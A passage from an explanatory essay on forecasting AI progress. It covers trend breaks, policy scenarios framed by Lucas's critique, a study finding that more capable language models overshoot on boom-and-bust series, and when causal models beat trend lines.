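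The median stays on the trend line for the first three years, because until then the chance of no break is above half, so a forecaster who publishes only a median would appear to be ignoring the risk. The median also depends heavily on the assumed probability of a break. With a 10% chance each year, the five-year median is still 15 doublings. With a 30% chance, it is 9.75 doublings, which puts the forecast quantity below the trend line by a factor of nearly 40.

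Now suppose the growth rate could also double permanently, and is as likely to double as to halve each year. The median returns to the trend line, because outcomes are as likely to be above the line as below it. The upper end of the interval becomes much higher, and the average outcome rises far above the median, because doubling the growth rate adds more growth than halving it removes. If slowdowns are more likely than speed-ups, the median may still fall below the line in a long forecast, though by less than before.

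Lindy's law offers a starting figure for the probability of a break, which a forecaster can adjust for pending laws and known dates. But a model that uses this probability also assumes that the forecaster knows what growth will be after a break. Tabor, in *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, objects that economic models which switch between a fixed set of regimes can't account for unforeseen changes. Tabor's own models specify only a range within which future parameters must lie.

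In the example, growth after a break might be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 doublings a year instead of exactly 1.5. A break in the first year would then give five-year growth of between 13× and 6,900×. The forecaster still has to choose the range, but using one shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the new regime would be like.

### Scenarios with stated rules

The probability of a break doesn't show a government what effect its own decision would have. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance, for example, still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts, and they recommend forecasting how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

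Lucas's argument implies that such a scenario should state the rule behind a policy as well as what the policy does at first. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year, and a government bans training runs larger than today's. If the law sets the ban to end after exactly one year, the company keeps buying chips and can do a training run three times as large when the ban ends. If the ban has no end date and the company expects it to last for many years, it stops buying more chips. If the government then lifts the ban after a year, the company's next training run will be no larger than today's. The ban lasts a year in both cases, but its effects differ because the company had different expectations about how long it would last.

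Published AI scenarios usually describe a path without giving a rule. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker offer one of the most explicit, forecasting that slower compute growth would delay a one-month time horizon by four years. Their model gives the same delay whether a loss of investor confidence or a licensing law slows compute growth, although companies would probably respond differently to each. *METR Time Horizons* draws three lines without connecting them to particular policies. Horizons double every 7 months in the first and every 3.5 months in the second, while in the third the doubling time lengthens from 3.5 to 7 months by the end of 2026.

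To write a scenario in the form Lucas recommended, a forecaster would have to specify the rule, when companies learn of it, how long they expect it to last and how they respond. The response is the hardest of these to specify. In the earlier toy example, the assumed response determined whether the policy cut effective compute by a factor of 5 or nearly 60. Stating the assumption in a scenario lets readers see it, but evidence about how companies would respond is still missing.

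Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would lead to a reassessment. For instance, forecasters should revise scenarios with long timelines if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The longest time horizon METR has published, 27 hours, is still less than one working week.

### Language models as forecasters

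A forecaster could ask a language model to weigh these possibilities, but more capable models may do worse at this than weaker ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study from May, tested 29 models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 on series that grow quickly and may then crash. For each question, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The researchers scored these with the continuous ranked probability score:

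$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less, $y$ is the actual outcome, and the last term is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a forecast that names a single value with certainty, the score is the size of the error.

In the main controlled experiment, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission, then peaked and fell. The models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The control series grew linearly before a similar drop. The researchers then ranked the models by accuracy and by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A negative correlation means that more capable models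 forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a similar drop | +0.61 |
| Strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

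The main text reports a correlation of +0.61 for the linear control, but an appendix reports no relationship. Either way, more capable models did not do worse on it. They also did better on short forecasts, with a correlation of +0.64 for measles two weeks ahead.

The more capable models recognized fast growth and raised their 90th-percentile forecasts to follow it, but barely changed their 10th-percentile forecasts. When growth ended, their upper estimates were far too high. Lack of knowledge was not the main problem, since four models identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stop Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was roughly seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the result for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

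Whether the more capable models forecast worse depends on how forecasts are scored. They did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. Forecasts with 90th percentiles of 10,000 and 10 million score nearly the same on a question about whether cases will exceed 1,000, but the continuous score penalizes the second heavily. On the long game forecasts, only 61% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%, so their 90th-percentile estimates were better calibrated, even though the continuous score penalized their misses more.

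This matters for AI forecasts, which usually measure errors in orders of magnitude and so give less weight to huge overshoots. Merrill and colleagues also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had already reversed, which favoured cautious forecasts. The measles data avoid this problem because they include every season with adequate records. AI trends, by contrast, have recently sped up, and a model that followed the growth would have done well. The study is a good reason to check a language model's upper percentiles, but it does not show that they are always too high.

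### When a causal model beats a trend line

A causal model has an advantage over a trend line when one of its inputs departs from its past path, the forecaster knows where that input is heading, and the input's effect stays the same. The Norwegian central bank's model came first in the 12-quarter test that Hendry cites, probably in part because the researchers gave it the actual future values of its outside inputs, which no real forecaster would have.

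The third condition can fail too. If compute growth halves, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's causal model predicts that time horizons will double every 14 months, while the old trend line still predicts 7. The model assumes that the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth stays at about 1. If the ratio is now about 1.7, as recent data imply, horizons would double about every 8 months, much closer to the trend line's prediction. The trend line leaves out both the slowdown in compute growth and the rise in the ratio, but these two errors nearly cancel out. Measured by growth rate, the causal model is more accurate than the trend line only if the ratio stays below 1.5.

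More detailed models can be sensitive to a single uncertain number. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast AI's experimental skill is improving into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend since December 2025 will continue. The 95% confidence interval for that trend's doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the causal model now has the same problem as extrapolating a short series.

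Adding causes also means estimating more parameters. Ge and colleagues sensibly separated basic abilities from reasoning, but they had so few models that they judged the fit on the same data they had used to estimate the parameters. Epoch AI's comparison on later data is a better test, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

Hendry's simulation showed that such changes in response are hard to detect, so a causal forecast needs a range for the response as well as for the input. If compute growth halved and the response constant were between 1 and 1.7, time horizons would double every 8 to 14 months.
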